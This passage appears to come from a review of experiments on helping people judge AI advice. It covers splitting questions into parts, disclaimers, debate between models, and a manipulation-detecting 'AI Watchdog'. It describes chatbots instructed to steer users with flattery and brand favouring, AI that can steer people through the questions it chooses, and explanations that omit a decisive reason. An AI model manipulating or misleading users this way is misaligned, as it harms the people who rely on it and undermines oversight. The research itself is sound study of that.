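People were wrong to find agreement reassuring here, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched. In many real systems, disagreement probably does predict errors, so agreement would be better evidence that the AI is right. But GPT-5.1 gave both verdicts and could easily make the same mistake about a car twice, so they are not equivalent to two independent opinions.

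The researchers propose showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict. This would remove the false reassurance, but nobody has yet shown that people would use the conflict to catch errors.

### Dividing a question into parts

Another remedy is to give people only part of the problem, since they can't copy an answer they haven't seen. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The model split each question into an average of nearly nine parts and answered them. People then answered the parts on which the model reported confidence below 80%, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

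The paper's description of the method says people saw the model's answers to these parts, but its discussion of the results says they didn't. This inconsistency matters a great deal because the method's supposed advantage over ordinary advice is that people think independently.

The researchers collected these answers only for the questions on which the model was least confident. Dividing the question raised accuracy by 10 points on a fact-finding task and 25 points on questions about long passages, but lowered it by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are very rough because there were only about 15 test questions per subject on average. The 25-point gain is also weak evidence about human judgement, because the method passed only 0.5% of the parts of those questions to people. The model must have supplied most of that improvement.

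Dividing questions into parts didn't help at all on tasks about detecting deception. In some of these tasks, people had to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about a topic such as gardening. The model divided the gardening questions into parts, but none of the parts was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. An AI that chooses the questions can steer people even if they don't see its answers.

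The same experiment also tested showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the low-confidence questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. They also tended to fixate on the first answer, even when the second was correct. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show that offering a second answer helps people catch errors.

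These methods have little room to help when the model is much better than the people checking it. Across the full test set, the model got 68.9% right and the majority answer of unaided people got 49.9% right. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The best rule for choosing between their answers reached 69.3%. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence gave no useful indication of when to ask a person. (The participants were lay people, so experts might have contributed more.)

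### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a disclaimer telling people to verify the information because the AI might lack context worked better than the more elaborate remedies. On LSAT questions, people who saw the disclaimer accepted more right advice and less wrong advice, widening the gap between the two acceptance rates from 10 points to 27. The disclaimer also took very little extra time.

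This result is encouraging but tentative. The researchers measured success by dividing the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. The disclaimer significantly improved this ratio on the LSAT (*p* = .04), but none of the other 11 comparisons with ordinary advice was significant, including the disclaimer's results on the jars. One significant result in 12 could easily be luck. The experiment also used only two LSAT questions, and people might learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

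Highlighting uncertain words seemed to make people more sceptical of all advice. The highlighted words were those to which the model had given a low probability, but a model can give a low probability to a particular wording and a high probability to the answer it expresses. People also rated this version as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice. Cohen and colleagues' puzzle results offer tentative evidence that probabilities for whole answers are easier to use.

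*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on warnings. People classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI was right on 50 of 60 pictures but always wrong on those with a particular 60/40 mix of colours. It gave no explanations. People then classified more pictures without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its mistake.

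The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment and warning | With AI: no warning → warning | After AI was switched off: no warning → warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 29% → 13% | 19% → 7% |
| 2: AI can be biased and make errors | 30% → 17% | 28% → 14% |
| 3: Same as experiment 2 | 35% → 32% | 24% → 15% |

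In the first two experiments, warnings reduced errors without making people noticeably worse on the pictures where the AI was right, so they improved judgement rather than just lowering agreement. But people hardly needed the AI for this task. In the third experiment, those without AI help misclassified these pictures only 4% of the time. Warnings may help most when people can already see the right answer and only need a reason to trust their own judgement.

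The third experiment used the same warning as the second and found almost no benefit while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people from copying the AI's mistake once it was off. The evidence is weak because the difference between 24% and 15% was not significant. More than 80% of each group said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, so knowing that the AI made mistakes didn't stop people from following its wrong advice.

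Vicente and Matute also recommend emphasising the AI's error rate over its accuracy. In the first experiment, people who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct misclassified the relevant pictures 20% of the time with the AI's help, compared with 13% for people who read that 20% were wrong. That difference could easily be due to chance. Stating the error rate is easy, so a company might as well do it, but the experiment doesn't show that the wording matters.

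### Adding a second AI

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The person no longer has to find the flaws in an explanation alone, because the opposing system has an incentive to point them out.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), language models that could read a long story debated a question about it, and people who couldn't read the story chose the winner. These judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered with neither the story nor a debate. Judges identified the truth more often when the debaters were more persuasive, even though training or selecting an AI to be persuasive sounds dangerous.

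An earlier experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), made a comparison closer to ordinary explained advice. Judges heard either a single expert arguing for an answer that was wrong half the time or two experts debating. They were right 74% of the time with one expert and 84% with two. Wrong answers had an advocate in both versions, so general distrust can't explain the improvement. However, the experts were human, so the result may not apply to AI.

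Both experiments used questions that a story could settle, and debaters could show the judge passages from it. Debate may help much less when the facts don't settle the answer, as with many loan applications. It also gives people more to read, which could be a serious burden for someone with hundreds of cases.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a lighter form of criticism. Their AI Watchdog is a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate model detects manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand. 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points. For example, it praised a hotel that was rated lower and cost more than another nearby.

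People followed 71.7% of the steered suggestions without help and 53.7% when the dog gave them warnings they could dismiss. Of the people who saw these warnings, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those without help. When people had to write a reply to each warning, they followed 63.0% of the steered suggestions, which was not significantly different from the rate without help. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand also did not significantly improve results. Each group had only 30 people, though, so the study could have missed moderate benefits.

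These results don't show that people became better at telling good suggestions from bad, because they may have become warier of everything the chatbot said. The paper doesn't report how often they followed the chatbot's harmless suggestions, and the dog gave about four apparent false alarms per person. Some of the steered suggestions may also have been sensible, since one of the tactics was to compliment the user and then make a suggestion. The hotel choice is easier to judge because one option had both a worse rating and a higher price.

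The second system could also steer people. The dog's warnings changed people's choices without making them any more aware of manipulation, and 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. A company could use the same kind of warning to turn people away from a competitor's honest advice. Mistaken warnings could have a similar effect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a faulty monitor led people away from accurate information.

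A monitor that reads every conversation could also reveal who is easiest to influence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want the monitor to run on the user's own device and be independently audited. Both precautions are sensible, but an audit would have to test the monitor's effect on good advice as well as bad.

Debate has a related weakness because it depends on the debaters disagreeing. It offers little protection if both systems make the same mistake or if the same company benefits from their agreement. The used-car experiment suggests that agreement between two systems could even make people less likely to catch the error.

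### Protection against deliberate steering

Few of these experiments tested a remedy against explanations designed to mislead. AI Watchdog did, with a chatbot instructed to manipulate people. The debate experiments come close, since one side had to defend a wrong answer. Bo and colleagues paired wrong advice with arguments for it, but didn't try to make those arguments especially deceptive. The fact-checking, used-car and divided-question experiments relied on mistakes the models made on their own, and Vicente and Matute's AI gave no reasons for its answers.

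None of these experiments tested a true explanation that leaves out the decisive reason, such as the bank's, which omits gender. A general warning wouldn't tell the applicant what was missing. AI Watchdog reads only the conversation, so it would have nothing to detect if every statement were accurate. A second AI, like a human examiner, could expose the omission only if the bank let it run test cases on the lending model.
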